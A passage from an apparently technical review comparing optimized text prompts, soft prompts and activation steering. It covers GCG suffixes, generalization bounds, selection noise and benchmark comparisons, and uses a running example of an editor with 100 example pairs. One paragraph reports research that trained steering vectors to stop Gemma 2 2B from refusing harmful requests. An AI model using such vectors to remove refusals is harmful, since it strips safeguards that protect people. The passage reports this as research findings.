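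The rewriting model may have turned German fragments in the suffix into a request for German, which other models would also follow. This could work less well for the editor, whose quality has no adequate name. A weaker rewriting model, Llama 3.1 8B, still raised Gemma 2 2B's success rate on new questions to 83.3 percent. But when Akar had it rewrite the suffix only at the end, the success rate fell to zero. GPT-5.5's rewrite at the end achieved 70.0 percent on Gemma and 93.3 percent on Llama. Evidently, the steps after a rewrite can restore an effect that the rewrite lost.

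Rewriting improved the answers but did not bring the final activations much closer to the target. A smaller distance is not a reliable sign of a better prompt, so the editor should choose between suffixes by grading their answers.

### Soft suffixes and recovered vectors

Akar also replaced the 20 tokens with 20 trainable vectors and minimized the same loss for each question. At α = 1, these soft suffixes succeeded 96.7 percent of the time on Gemma 2 2B, compared with 53.3 percent for text suffixes, and 93.3 percent of the time on Qwen3 1.7B, compared with 80.0 percent. So the target at α = 1 was strong enough to produce German. The text suffixes succeeded less often either because no sequence of 20 tokens could match the target closely enough or because GCG failed to find one that could.

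At α = 2, the soft suffixes reached 93.3 percent on Gemma but dropped to 70.0 percent on Qwen, which often returned empty answers. Akar suggests that the vector was too strong and pushed the activations to extreme values. Text suffixes reached 96.7 percent with the same target, perhaps because they couldn't match the target as closely as the soft suffixes did.

Replacing each soft vector with its nearest token embedding produced no German answers. Training a soft prompt therefore didn't give these users a quicker way to find a text prompt.

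The search can also run in reverse, from text to a steering vector. For each question, Akar subtracted the markers' activations without the suffix from those with it, then removed the suffix and added the difference at the markers. On Gemma, these vectors produced German answers to 50.0 percent of questions at α = 1 and 63.3 percent at α = 2. Averaging the 30 differences into one vector raised these rates to 66.7 and 80.0 percent. The average probably cancels effects specific to single questions, as it does in the ordinary steering method.

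Even the best recovered vector did slightly worse than the suffixes. One possible reason is that the answer's tokens can attend to a suffix directly, while a recovered vector captures only the suffix's effect on the markers. Another possible reason is that Akar adds differences at four successive layers, which probably counts some of the change more than once. Each difference is the prompt's total effect up to that layer, which Heyman and Vandeputte distinguish from the part that one layer adds.

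Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *One Token Can Be Enough*, explain how editing an existing token can replace an added prompt token within one attention head. Suppose the existing token has attention score s and value v, and the prompt token has score s_p and value v_p. The edit must give the existing token

new score = s + s_p

new value = (s·v + s_p·v_p) / (s + s_p).

With s = 2, v = (1, 0), s_p = 1 and v_p = (0, 3), the new score is 3 and the new value is (2/3, 1). The two original tokens contribute 2 × (1, 0) + 1 × (0, 3) = (2, 3) to the head's weighted sum, and the edited token contributes the same amount, 3 × (2/3, 1) = (2, 3). Adding one vector to the token's activation can change both the score and the value as required, provided that some direction in activation space affects the score but not the value.

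This match is exact for one query. Later tokens have different queries, and the possible error grows in proportion to a query's distance from the set of queries for which the match holds. Adding more prompt tokens or steering more tokens shrinks this set, and generally increased the error in OLMo 3 7B. Zhu and Zhu hold the surrounding activations fixed and do not claim that the equivalence extends to a whole model.

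They also tested ordinary steering vectors on four models and five tasks. Steering only one or five tokens, starting with the last prompt token, often kept much of the effect of steering the whole answer. This makes Akar's choice to match only the markers more plausible, since a brief change just before the answer can affect all of it.

### How far the German result goes

With 30 questions, each answer changes the score by 3.3 percentage points. A score of 26 out of 30 is consistent with a true success rate between about 70 and 95 percent. The suffixes' lead over the fixed-sentence search on Gemma is too large to be chance, but they trail steering by only one question, which is little evidence that steering is better.

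Most runs also used a single random seed. Each shared suffix came from one search, so the seven-question improvement from rewriting on Gemma could be partly due to chance. But Akar repeated the experiments on steering strength and suffix length with five seeds on Gemma. Results varied between seeds, but α = 2 remained the best strength.

Akar argues that the steering target limits how well a suffix can do. On Gemma, however, the soft suffixes reached 93.3 percent at α = 2 and the rewritten text suffix reached 96.7 percent on new questions, both above the 90.0 percent for steering at the markers. These differences are one and two questions, so they may be due to chance. But a suffix can also affect the answer directly through attention, so it need not fail in every case where the vector it imitates fails.

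The thesis doesn't score the most obvious comparison, a plain request for German. Akar used "Please answer in German" only as a starting point for the search. The optimized suffixes that came from it succeeded on 86.7 to 100 percent of questions across four models, no more than those that started from a row of x's. The original sentence may have worked just as well without optimization. The thesis also gives no score for the models with neither steering nor a suffix, so the share of the gap closed is unknown. That share would nearly equal the success rate if the models almost always answered English questions in English.

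Akar built the steering vector from examples, much as the editor would, but the target can be named in three words, "Answer in German". Models have had a lot of training on that request, so text that produces the behavior exists. The experiment shows that a search can find such text from activations alone, but not that suitable text exists for a quality no one can name. Akar warns that success depends heavily on the concept.

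The editor could run the same search with her own vector. If answers produced with the suffix score as well on new questions as the steered ones, she has a text prompt that matches steering in behavior. If they score worse, she could train a soft suffix on the same target. If that succeeds, it would show that the target works and that the problem is the text tokens or the search.

### What text can reach in principle

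Text prompts, like soft prompts, lose influence as the answer gets longer. *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* proves that, for any fixed transformer, the prompt hardly changes the average loss per token if the answer is long enough compared with the prompt.

A prompt can make a behavior nearly certain with almost no change in the average loss, because the loss measures how well the model predicts each token after seeing all the earlier ones. For example, three words can set the language of a long answer. Suppose a request for German raises the probability of a German opening from 0.001 to 0.9. The log probability of the opening rises by ln 900, or about 6.8. If the model can predict the rest equally well from the opening alone, the average gain over 300 tokens is only 0.023 per token.

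Despite the limit, a short prompt may be enough for the editor if a patient opening sentence makes the next one patient too. But if the quality she wants depends on later choices that the earlier sentences don't suggest, such as where to stop explaining, the prompt may have lost its influence before the model makes them.

Longer prompts can avoid this loss of influence. The paper proves that for some transformers, a prompt whose length grows in proportion to the answer can substantially improve performance on some tasks, however long the answer. In a small experiment on 90 competition mathematics problems, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model solved 12 both without help and when told to provide a strict step-by-step proof. It solved 42 when each prompt contained a hint about a tenth as long as the solution. The hints were condensed from the solutions, so a prompt for unseen questions could not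 include them. When the model received all 90 hints with every problem, it solved only 30, and its errors included applying ideas from the wrong hint.

Soft prompts don't share all of these limits. Earlier proofs that prompting can make a transformer reproduce any finite set of answers rely on soft prompts, whose vectors need not match any token's. The proofs for text prompts rely on transformers built for the purpose. None of these results shows whether a particular trained model has a text prompt for the editor's quality, because the proofs concern worst cases, sufficiently long answers or specially constructed networks.

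## Overfitting and instability with few examples

The editor has 100 pairs and can't easily get more. Examples of answering in German would be easy to add, but only someone who recognizes the quality she wants can add to her set. A prompt fitted to so few answers may overfit, doing well on them and worse on new ones because it has captured an accidental feature such as topic or length. A soft prompt of 20 vectors can easily overfit, since it has 81,920 adjustable numbers and her saved answers contain only 30,000 tokens.

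People can at least look for accidental features in a readable prompt. In *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent*, Lumer, Sen and colleagues (2026) optimized the prompt of an AI agent that writes reports with citations. They used GEPA, a search method that rewrites instructions in response to written criticism. Nearly half of the winning prompt was a list of training questions with their answers. Because they could read the list, they could test whether it mattered. If a soft prompt or a string of gibberish had stored the same information, they would have had no reason to look for it.

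### Selection noise

A search can disappoint even if none of its candidates overfits, because the top score is partly luck, as in the editor's two-round search. Suppose the editor scores each candidate on 24 validation pairs, which she uses only for choosing between candidates, and every candidate truly succeeds on 60 percent of questions. The standard error of each score is

√(0.6 × 0.4 / 24) = 0.10, or 10 points.

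The highest of 20 independent draws from a normal distribution is, on average, 1.87 standard errors above the mean. If 20 candidate prompts all have a true success rate of 60 percent, the best-scoring one would therefore appear to succeed about 79 percent of the time, but only 60 percent of the time on new questions.

In practice the errors aren't independent, because all the candidates answer the same questions. An unusually hard set lowers every score together and doesn't help any one candidate win. If ρ is the correlation between the candidates' errors, the expected inflation is

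1.87 × standard error × √(1 − ρ).

The winner would appear to succeed 74 percent of the time if ρ were 0.4, and 66 percent if it were 0.9.

Both values are realistic. The averages and spreads that Lumer and colleagues report imply a correlation of about 0.4 between the scores of their original and optimized prompts. Ji (2026), in *More Debate, Same Evidence*, used a similar search to improve a panel of three AI judges that decide whether evidence supports a claim. The original prompts and all seven alternatives failed on the same 49 of 120 test examples, and the correlation between the scores of the original and the best alternative was about 0.9.

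Randomness in the answers adds to the problem. Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *p1*, split the variance of candidates' scores into two parts:

variance of scores ≈ variance from random answers + variance from real differences between prompts.

If the true success rates of candidate prompts have a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, their variance is 25 squared percentage points. Scoring each prompt on one answer to each of 24 questions, with a 60 percent chance of success on each, adds a variance of 100 from chance. Noise would then make up four fifths of the variance in scores. Sampling more answers to each question reduces this noise but doesn't correct for unrepresentative questions. When Lumer and colleagues scored every answer three times, results varied less between runs (0.018 instead of 0.037), but the prompts did no better on new tasks.

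### Searches with 24 to 64 examples

Two versions of Ji's prompts tied at 16 correct out of 24 on the examples used to develop them. On the 120 test examples, one scored 59.2 percent and the other 50.8 percent, while the original prompts scored 53.3 percent. Scores on 24 examples have a standard error of about 10 points, which is too large to detect a difference of eight points.

Even the better version's lead may be partly due to luck. It corrected seven of the original's errors and introduced none. If each change were equally likely to help or hurt, all seven would go the same way with probability 2 × 0.5^7, or 1.6 percent. But Ji tested seven alternatives, and correcting for that raises the probability to 11 percent. The same version gained 5 points on a second set of 120 examples, which makes a real improvement more likely. Repeated runs of the original prompts differed by about 3.3 points.

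Lumer and colleagues used 24 tasks for training, 24 for validation and 500 for testing, with no topic in more than one set. On a scale from 0 to 1, the winning prompt raised the validation score from 0.672 to 0.874, a gain of 0.202, but raised the test score from 0.702 to 0.781, a gain of only 0.079. Two more searches with different random seeds gained 0.290 and 0.147 in validation and 0.130 and 0.112 in testing. The test score rose in all three runs, but by 0.034 to 0.160 less than the validation score.

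The team ruled out the list of memorized answers as the cause of the overstatement, because the prompt gained just 0.090 on the 24 training questions themselves. They attribute the overstatement to selection noise. Their figures imply that a gain measured on 24 tasks has a standard error of about 0.065. Choosing the best of seven candidates would account for about half of the first run's overstatement on average, and ordinary luck could account for the rest.

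The kind of feedback also mattered. GEPA normally received separate comments on whether each link worked, whether the source was relevant and whether it supported the claim. Prompts found with these comments gained 0.075 on new tasks, while those found when the grader returned only a single number lost 0.021. Each figure averages only two searches, but the result is a concern for the editor because she can't name the components of the quality she wants, and a classifier or a count of wins gives her only a number.

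Singh (2026) reports in *MAGE* that, with 30 training examples, GEPA's prompts for GPT-4o mini averaged 34.0 percent on 50 arithmetic problems, compared with 62.4 percent for the unoptimized prompt. Singh ran five seeds and attributes the lower score to overfitting.

Overfitting probably isn't the whole explanation. The unoptimized prompt scored only about 33 percent on the training problems, so the two sets must have differed in difficulty or grading. In the one run Singh reports step by step, GEPA raised training accuracy only to 40 percent, whereas an overfitted prompt should do very well on its training examples. Singh also used a separate implementation of GEPA. On logic puzzles, again with 30 training examples, its prompts averaged 79.2 percent, the same as the unoptimized prompt. The arithmetic result shows that a search can make a prompt much worse, but not how often having few examples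 is the cause.

Results also varied widely between seeds. When Singh increased the number of candidates per round from three to five in one variant of the search, average accuracy rose from 39.3 to 55.6 percent, but the standard deviation between runs rose from 4.7 to 17.5 points, with only three runs at five candidates. Liu and colleagues found smaller standard deviations for GEPA, 0.5 to 2.4 points over three seeds on seven tasks, using a stronger model and 500 test questions per task.

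Gao and colleagues provide clearer evidence of overfitting. They trained a model to write prompts that help Qwen3 4B obey precise formatting and wording rules. They varied the number of training questions while keeping the total number of sampled answers the same, then tested the prompts on 294 questions with rules that were not in the training set.

| Training questions | Gain on training questions (points) | Gain on new questions (points) |
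|---|---|---|
| 64 | 15 | 4.4 |
| 16 | 18 | 2.4 |
| 4 | 25 | 0.7 |
| 1 | 38 | 0.3 |

With fewer questions, the prompts fitted the training set better and helped less on new questions.

On competition mathematics, by contrast, training on all 30 problems barely changed accuracy on new ones (47.0 to 47.2 percent), while training on just two raised it to 54.0 percent. Different prompts worked best on different problems, so averaging over many problems hid the differences between candidate prompts. The team chose the two problems on which candidates' scores varied most. The editor wants the same quality in every answer, so her task is probably more like following formatting rules than solving mathematics problems, and she should use as many pairs as she can.

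### Why readable prompts get tighter bounds

A generalization bound limits how much worse a prompt can do on new questions than on its training examples. It applies to a score between 0 and 1, such as the share of answers that lack the desired quality. For one prompt chosen in advance, the probability that its true error exceeds its measured error on n examples by more than ε is at most e^(−2nε²), by a standard inequality.

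A search considers many prompts, each with its own chance of looking good by luck. To cover them all, we choose a probability P for every prompt before seeing the examples, and allow each one a failure probability of δ × P. Since the values of P add up to 1, the total chance of failure is at most δ. Setting e^(−2nε²) equal to δ × P and solving for ε gives

true error ≤ measured error + √[(−ln P + ln(1/δ)) / 2n].

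If P is the probability a language model assigns to the prompt, then −ln P is the prompt's cross-entropy summed over its tokens. Readable text has a higher P and therefore a smaller penalty. At most e^80 prompts can have a probability of at least e^(−80), compared with at most e^200 for a threshold of e^(−200). A search limited to the smaller group has fewer chances to find a prompt that fits the examples by luck.

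In the earlier example, a readable 20-token prompt had an average cross-entropy of 4 and a gibberish one had 10, for totals of 80 and 200. With 100 examples and δ = 0.1, the margins are

readable: √(82.3/200) = 0.64

gibberish: √(202.3/200) = 1.01.

The second margin is useless because no error rate can exceed 1. For a soft prompt of 81,920 numbers at 16 bits each, the margin is far larger, about 67, if every possible setting has the same probability. The soft prompt may still work, but this argument can't guarantee it.

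Madras, Safyan and Zhang (2025), in *Prompts Generalize with Low Data*, tested a more refined bound on prompts for detecting hate speech with Gemini 2.0 Flash. Earlier bounds were tight only with far more data, such as 10,000 labeled images. They made P more informative by giving a language model a sentence about the task and having it score each prompt. They then searched for the prompt with the lowest bound and for the one with the lowest training error.

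| Search target | −ln P | Training error | Test error | Bound, adjusted to 160 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training error | 83.3 | 8.7% | 14.1% | 95.3% |
| Bound | 17.4 | 13.1% | 11.2% | 46.8% |

The first search chose a long question listing protected groups and motives, and the second chose "Is this hate speech?" The short prompt did worse on the training examples and better on the test examples, as the theory would suggest, but the confidence intervals for the test errors overlap. The tighter of the two bounds was still four times the actual error.

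The editor would have to use a vaguer sentence, such as "These are instructions for answering library questions," or derive the sentence from some of her pairs, which then couldn't count toward n.

She can get a better guarantee by choosing one prompt and then grading it on 20 untouched pairs. The −ln P term drops out of the formula, and the margin is √(2.3/40), or 24 points, compared with the earlier 64 points for the readable prompt. The 24-point margin also applies to gibberish and soft prompts.

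### Using 100 pairs carefully

The editor should sort her pairs by subject and put each subject entirely into one set, so that the untouched pairs cover different subjects from the rest. If questions about local history appear in both training and testing, a prompt fitted to local history will look better than it is. When Lumer and colleagues tested their winning prompt on fresh questions about training topics, the gain was 0.112 instead of 0.079.

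She should also run the search with several seeds and report the average and the spread, because the best run alone can be misleading. Singh's full method averaged 46.4 percent on the arithmetic problems, but its best seed reached 60 percent. If she changes the split for each of five runs so that every pair is tested once, she gets 100 test answers instead of 20. At a 60 percent success rate, the standard error would fall from 11 points to about 5. The combined result measures the search method rather than any single prompt, and she needs that for a comparison with steering.

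The soft-prompt procedure stops training when the validation loss no longer falls, which limits how closely a prompt can fit the training pairs. Early stopping also selects one version of the prompt from many, but successive versions are similar, so their errors are highly correlated and the selection makes the validation result look only slightly better than it should. GEPA's prompts also got worse when Lumer and colleagues let the search continue. The last two candidates were longer than their parent and scored 0.069 and 0.034 lower in validation.

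However, shorter prompts aren't necessarily better. When Liu and colleagues limited the length of GEPA's prompts, the prompts became 38 percent shorter, but average accuracy stayed at about 71 percent. A fluency penalty matches the bound more closely because it accounts for improbable text as well as length.

Resampling, which Liu and colleagues used to choose among candidate prompts, can show that one prompt's lead depends on a few questions, but it can't correct for a set of 30 validation questions that happens to favor that prompt. With the rest of their method in place, accuracy was 73.8 percent with one resample and 74.8 percent with 20, a difference well within the margin of error.

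### Steering vectors under the same tests

Computing a difference-of-means vector requires no search, so selection noise doesn't affect its direction. But the editor still has to choose a layer and a steering strength, and eight layers and ten strengths make 80 candidates. If their errors were independent, the best of 80 equally good settings would appear to succeed 84 percent of the time on 24 pairs, compared with 79 percent for the best of 20 prompts. Neighboring settings give similar results, so the real inflation would be smaller. She should still choose the settings on validation pairs and test them on unused ones, as she does with prompts.

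Her 100 pairs are probably enough to estimate the direction. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) computed vectors for 36 behaviors in Llama 2 7B from small samples and compared them with vectors from 500 pairs. For most behaviors, the cosine similarity (1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones) exceeded 0.9 with 100 pairs and 0.95 with 150. *VSPO* (2026) found a similar pattern in behavior, where a score for expertise rose quickly over the first 100 to 150 pairs and then leveled off. In *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025), vectors from small datasets worked best at low strengths, while those from larger datasets tolerated stronger steering before the answers deteriorated.

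A simple model explains why averaging helps. Suppose each pair's difference equals the true direction plus unrelated noise s times as long. The average of n pairs then has a cosine similarity to the true direction of about

1 / √(1 + s²/n).

With s = 5, one pair gives 0.20, 15 pairs give 0.61 and 100 give 0.89.

A stable direction can still fail on individual questions. Braun trained each steering vector on 250 pairs and tested it on 500 questions with two possible answers. Steering made the wanted answer less likely relative to the other one on about a third of the questions, ranging from 3 to 50 percent depending on the behavior. Adding instructions or examples to the training prompts changed the vectors' directions but didn't make steering more reliable, so better training text may not solve the problem.

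Steering worked better for behaviors whose pairs had similar differences, and where activations with and without the behavior overlapped less along the steering direction. The editor can check how similar the differences are before grading any answers, by measuring the cosine similarity between each pair's difference and the average of the other 99. She should leave the pair she is checking out of the average, because even 100 unrelated directions each have a similarity of about 0.1 to an average that includes them.

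Optimized prompts also make some answers worse. The winning prompt from Lumer and colleagues lowered the score on 147 of 500 test tasks, or 29 percent, close to Braun's average for steering. The figures aren't strictly comparable, because some of the 147 declines must come from random variation in the agent's reports and their grading. Braun's measurements don't have that randomness, because they track changes in the model's scores for fixed answers. A fair comparison would count reversals for both methods on the same questions.

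Steering with a single example is much less predictable. Akar describes a method that subtracts the activations of one contrasting pair, which leaves that pair's peculiarities in the vector. Researchers have also used gradient descent on a single example to train vectors that make a chosen answer more or less likely. On Gemma 2 2B, they trained 24 vectors to stop the model from refusing harmful requests. The best succeeded on 96.9 percent of test requests, but only three exceeded 70 percent. The top score overstates how well a new vector would do, because the best vector was selected on the test set. On Llama 3.1 8B, the researchers instead trained a vector on one example but needed a handful of validation requests to tune it and check whether it worked. It succeeded on 93.1 percent of the test requests.

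## Measured comparisons of optimized prompts and steering

The editor could use her 100 pairs to make a pasted prompt, a written instruction, a string of tokens, a soft prompt or a steering vector. Researchers have compared several of these methods, but in most comparisons they gave prompting and steering different information or different amounts of tuning, which can determine which method does better.

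### What a fair comparison needs

A comparison of optimized prompts and steering should use the same model and the same examples for both. A difference-of-means vector also uses ordinary answers as a contrast, so the prompt search should have access to those too. If the target behavior has no adequate description, neither method should use a description.

The prompt and the steering vector should also get similar tuning effort. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) introduces a steering method called CCS and reports that tuning it separately for each concept raised its AxBench scores by 0.14 to 0.19 on a scale of 0 to 2. An untuned prompt could therefore lose to a tuned vector by that much because of tuning alone. The editor tested six instructions on 20 questions each, so an equal search for steering would test six combinations of layer and strength on the same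 questions. She would then score the best instruction and the best vector on pairs that neither search had used.

The scores must cover fluency as well as the target, because strong steering can bring out a trait while damaging the text. Heyman and Vandeputte tested difference-of-means steering on Qwen 2.5 7B. With coherence at 80 out of 100, steering had an average trait score of 74.8, compared with 71.6 for the written prompt. When steered answers had to be as coherent as prompted ones, the steering score fell to 34.8. Other side effects matter too, but *Does Steering Break Your Model?* points out that AxBench checks only fluency and instruction following besides the target, and that tests of other effects are scattered across separate benchmarks.

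Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, compared steering with prompting on 50 behaviors, but their comparison fails several of these requirements. They prompted both GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 8B but steered only Llama, so any gap between steered Llama and prompted GPT-4 is partly due to the difference between the models. Compared with prompted Llama, steering scored slightly higher on personality traits (90.8 versus 87.9 out of 100) and much lower on imitating public figures (51.4 versus 89.1). The prompted Llama may also have been a different model from the steered one, because one figure caption gives the baseline as Llama 2 70B. Steered answers averaged 44.0 for relevance, while the two prompted models averaged 78.6 and 82.4, so many of the steered answers that showed the right personality may have ignored the question.

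### AxBench and later steering methods

AxBench's concepts come from a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) notes that these concepts are often very fine-grained and that the test questions are not designed for them. For the prompting baseline, a language model turns the concept's description into an instruction. In an example from Bao and colleagues, the instruction requires references to programming constructs and data structures, and the question is how to make a cake. Steering methods can learn from 72 examples per concept, with answers written by a stronger model.

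The table shows scores that Heyman and Vandeputte collected for two Gemma models.

| Method | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Written prompt | 0.731 | 1.075 |
| Difference of means | 0.178 | 0.322 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.509 | 0.630 |
| RePS, one vector | 0.606 | 0.892 |
| HyperSteer | 0.742 | 1.091 |
| Replacement model, all layers | 0.871 | 1.120 |

ReFT-r1, from the original benchmark, trains a vector to make the example answers probable. *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) introduced RePS, which trains on preferences between answers and substantially narrowed the gap with prompting. In *On representation steering* (July 2025), Wu still concluded that steering lagged behind prompting on AxBench and advised researchers always to start with a prompting baseline.

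HyperSteer and the replacement model beat the prompt on both Gemma models, but these methods rely on written instructions. HyperSteer uses a network that takes a steering instruction as input and predicts the edit, and the replacement model is trained to reproduce a prompt's effect on activations. Steering trained only on the example answers has had mixed results. Constant vectors at every layer beat the prompt on the smaller Gemma, scoring 0.792, but lost to it on the larger one, scoring 0.757. Bao and colleagues' prompt-only vectors showed the same pattern.

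The type of target affects the ranking. In the CCS experiments, prompting still did best on AxBench, but CCS beat prompting on tests of truthfulness, personality and emotion in all three models. The paper suggests that explicit instructions are especially good at controlling topics, which would favor prompting on AxBench.

The choice of labels matters too. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) revisited steering with sparse-autoencoder features, one of the weakest methods in AxBench. It matched features to tags people had put on Stack Exchange posts, such as "baseball", instead of using labels written by a language model, and chose each feature's steering strength by cross-validation. With several sets of tags, steering Gemma 2 9B worked about as well as AxBench's LoRA fine-tuning, but not as well as prompting. Prompting also improved, perhaps because the simpler labels were clearer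 to the model.

These results are little evidence about a target without a description, because AxBench's prompts state the criterion, which steering methods have to learn from examples. The editor's prompt would not have that advantage. Jørgensen and Hansen add that the comparison can seem unfair because the model was trained to follow instructions.

Researchers could adapt AxBench to her case by showing the descriptions only to the judge. A search algorithm would then write a prompt from the same 72 examples that steering uses. Hewitt and colleagues came close when they learned words for five AxBench concepts, but they compared those words with full descriptions, not with steering vectors.

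### Searching for prompts that point away from a persona

Saini, Tang and Liu (2026), in *Bridging Mechanistic Interpretability and Prompt Engineering with Gradient Ascent*, made one of the few direct comparisons between searched prompts and a steering vector built from similar data. They tried to reduce sycophancy, hallucination (choosing false answers) and a preference for short-term reward.

Their first method, RESGA, computes a vector v by subtracting the mean activation of examples without the tendency from the mean of examples with it. It then searches for a prompt that turns the model's activation e away from v:

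score = −(e·v)/‖e‖ − λ × average cross-entropy.

The activation comes from one layer, at the last token of a question with the prompt appended. Dividing by the activation's length stops a prompt from scoring higher just by making the activation larger. For example, if v = (0.5, −0.2), an activation of (3, 4) has length 5 and scores −0.7/5 = −0.14 before the fluency penalty, while (−3, 4) scores 2.3/5 = 0.46. This search rewards only movement away from v, whereas Akar's tried to match a steered activation.

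The second method, SAEGA, builds v from the 20 sparse-autoencoder features whose activity differs most between the two sets of examples. Both methods use EPO, which keeps the best prompt at each level of fluency. It ran for 1,000 rounds with 100 prompts of eight tokens each.

Saini and colleagues compared the results with an unprompted model, a handwritten instruction such as "Answer honestly", direct steering with a difference vector, GCG and ProTeGi. GCG optimized the model's output directly, and ProTeGi used GPT-4o to criticize and rewrite prompts. Every question had fixed answer options. Scores are the percentage of questions on which the model gave an undesirable answer the highest probability, so lower is better. The models were Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B.

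| Task and model | Unprompted | Handwritten prompt | Direct steering | GCG | ProTeGi | RESGA | SAEGA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy, Llama | 72.48 | 70.50 | 54.50 | 55.83 | 54.77 | 49.86 | 49.84 |
| Sycophancy, Qwen | 86.00 | 72.00 | 79.00 | 73.50 | 56.13 | 50.63 | 49.95 |
| Sycophancy, Gemma | 82.00 | 80.00 | 80.00 | 58.70 | 71.51 | 62.65 | 70.70 |
| Hallucination, Llama | 51.45 | 50.72 | 50.72 | 46.95 | 48.17 | 45.12 | 46.95 |
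| Hallucination, Qwen | 45.00 | 34.78 | 36.96 | 45.12 | 46.95 | 41.46 | 40.85 |
| Hallucination, Gemma | 57.97 | 55.07 | 57.25 | 54.27 | 38.41 | 51.22 | 49.14 |
| Short-term reward, Llama | 54.00 | 52.00 | 47.50 | 48.50 | 42.50 | 38.50 | 31.50 |
| Short-term reward, Qwen | 55.00 | 46.00 | 47.50 | 48.00 | 20.99 | 38.50 | 40.50 |
| Short-term reward, Gemma | 58.00 | 38.00 | 51.50 | 51.50 | 47.49 | 34.50 | 38.50 |
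| Average | 62.43 | 55.45 | 56.10 | 53.60 | 47.44 | 45.83 | 46.44 |

The paper's abstract reports an improvement on sycophancy of "49.90% compared with 79.24%". The first figure is SAEGA's average on Llama and Qwen, and the second is the average for the same two models unprompted, (72.48 + 86.00)/2. The abstract leaves out Gemma, on which SAEGA lowered sycophancy only from 82.00 to 70.70 percent. Across all three models, the average is 56.83 percent with SAEGA and 80.16 percent unprompted. On Llama and Qwen alone, direct steering averages 66.75 percent and ProTeGi 55.45 percent, so SAEGA beats ProTeGi, the next-best method, by less than six points.

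RESGA and SAEGA each beat direct steering in eight of the nine combinations of task and model. The exception was hallucination on Qwen, where the handwritten prompt did best. ProTeGi beat steering in seven combinations, and its overall average was only 1.61 points behind RESGA's. Most of the advantage over steering therefore didn't require a search over tokens.

The direction v mattered to the token search. When Saini and colleagues replaced it with a random direction, sycophancy stayed between 74 and 85 percent. They also report that aiming at v works better than optimizing the task score directly. But the nine scores for that test are identical to GCG's, so the test adds no independent evidence.

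Starting the search from a sentence made some prompts more readable. For example, one search started from "It is important to correct misconceptions respectfully.", which scored 71.15 percent, and produced "question. It is essential to correct misconceptions", which scored 51.72 percent.

### Problems with the persona scores

Saini and colleagues treat 50 percent sycophancy as ideal because the model's answers then neither favor nor oppose the user's opinion. But a model that answered at random would also score 50 percent, and they describe SAEGA's behavior as statistically indistinguishable from random choice. The prompts had little effect on how well the models predicted ordinary text, which rules out severe general damage but doesn't show whether their answers still depended on the question.

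Some prompts exploited the answer labels. In sycophancy questions, for example, the undesirable answer was often option A, and some prompts included the letter B, which made the model more likely to choose B. SAEGA scored lowest on short-term reward with Llama, and its sample prompt for that setting contains "Answerologists: B". Swapping the labels would show how much of the improvement remains without this effect.

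The hallucination comparison between steering and searched prompts may also mix two sets of questions. Eight of the nine scores for the unprompted model, the handwritten prompt and direct steering correspond to a whole number of questions out of 138 (51.45 percent is 71/138). Eleven of the twelve scores for the other methods correspond to a whole number out of 164 (46.95 percent is 77/164).

Tuning effort was unequal too. The main text gives detailed settings for the prompt search but no steering strength, even though steering depends heavily on it. Saini and colleagues picked prompts by their performance on validation data and report final results on validation splits. If these are the same questions, selection inflates the prompts' scores somewhat. Most of the scores for short-term reward are consistent with a set of 200 questions, which would give a standard error of about 3.5 points.

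The experiment is still useful to the editor because it shows that a vector from examples can guide a search for text. She would reverse the sign to move toward the quality she wants, then grade complete answers. All the scores here come from choices between fixed options, so they don't measure how fluent a written answer is.

### Imitating people from their own texts

Personal writing is closer to a target defined by examples, since few people could describe their own style well enough for a model to reproduce it. Chen and colleagues tested several methods on 200 users with Llama 3 8B. The table gives a GPT-5 judge's average ratings of how well the output fits the user. LaMP contains short texts and LongLaMP longer ones.

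| Method | LaMP-4 | LaMP-5 | LongLaMP-3 | LongLaMP-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No personalization | 1.12 | 1.13 | 1.10 | 1.08 |
| Five random examples in the prompt | 1.16 | 1.27 | 1.16 | 1.20 |
| Examples retrieved for each request | 1.29 | 1.47 | 1.31 | 1.49 |
| Fine-tuned adapter for each user (OPPU) | 1.96 | 2.01 | 1.98 | 1.92 |
| Contrastive steering (StyleVector) | 1.95 | 2.02 | 1.98 | 1.85 |
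| GLASS | 2.09 | 2.16 | 2.13 | 1.99 |

Zhang and colleagues' StyleVector performed about as well as the adapters and far better than examples in the prompt. GLASS, Chen and colleagues' own method, combines a vector for the user's overall style with vectors for particular kinds of request.

Part of the steering methods' lead may come from having more data. Chen and colleagues set the history size to five for all methods, but computed GLASS's overall style vector by averaging over all of a user's past responses. Without that vector, GLASS's ROUGE-L score on LaMP-4 fell from 0.164 to 0.138, close to the 0.131 of the model without personalization. Chen and colleagues also tuned GLASS's layers and strengths on validation data.

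The layout of the example prompts may also have been unclear. On LaMP-5, five random examples lowered ROUGE-L from 0.388 to 0.138, a drop large enough to suggest that the model often failed to produce the requested kind of text.

Popp, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Steering Vectors and Adapter Weights for Few-Shot Author-Style Transfer*, limited the data more strictly. They had Qwen3 4B write a scientific paper's abstract from its outline and tried to match the author's style using three of the author's other abstracts. A classifier then guessed the author from the generated abstract. They tested authors whose other papers were in the training data and entirely new authors. Quality is the percentage of comparisons in which a judge preferred the generated abstract to the author's own. The shares of the gap closed are calculated from the accuracies they reported.

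| Method | Known authors: accuracy | Gap closed | Quality | New authors: accuracy | Gap closed | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outline only | 31.0 | 0% | 97.9 | 22.9 | 0% | 97.4 |
| Three abstracts in the prompt | 28.1 | −13% | 91.5 | 18.3 | −25% | 90.2 |
| Difference-of-means steering | 34.5 | 16% | 94.3 | 26.2 | 18% | 95.1 |
| Predicted steering vector | 35.0 | 18% | 89.6 | 28.4 | 30% | 87.5 |
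| Predicted LoRA adapter | 36.5 | 25% | 91.3 | 31.4 | 46% | 95.5 |
| Shared LoRA adapter plus three abstracts | 49.8 | 85% | 38.1 | 37.5 | 78% | 39.0 |
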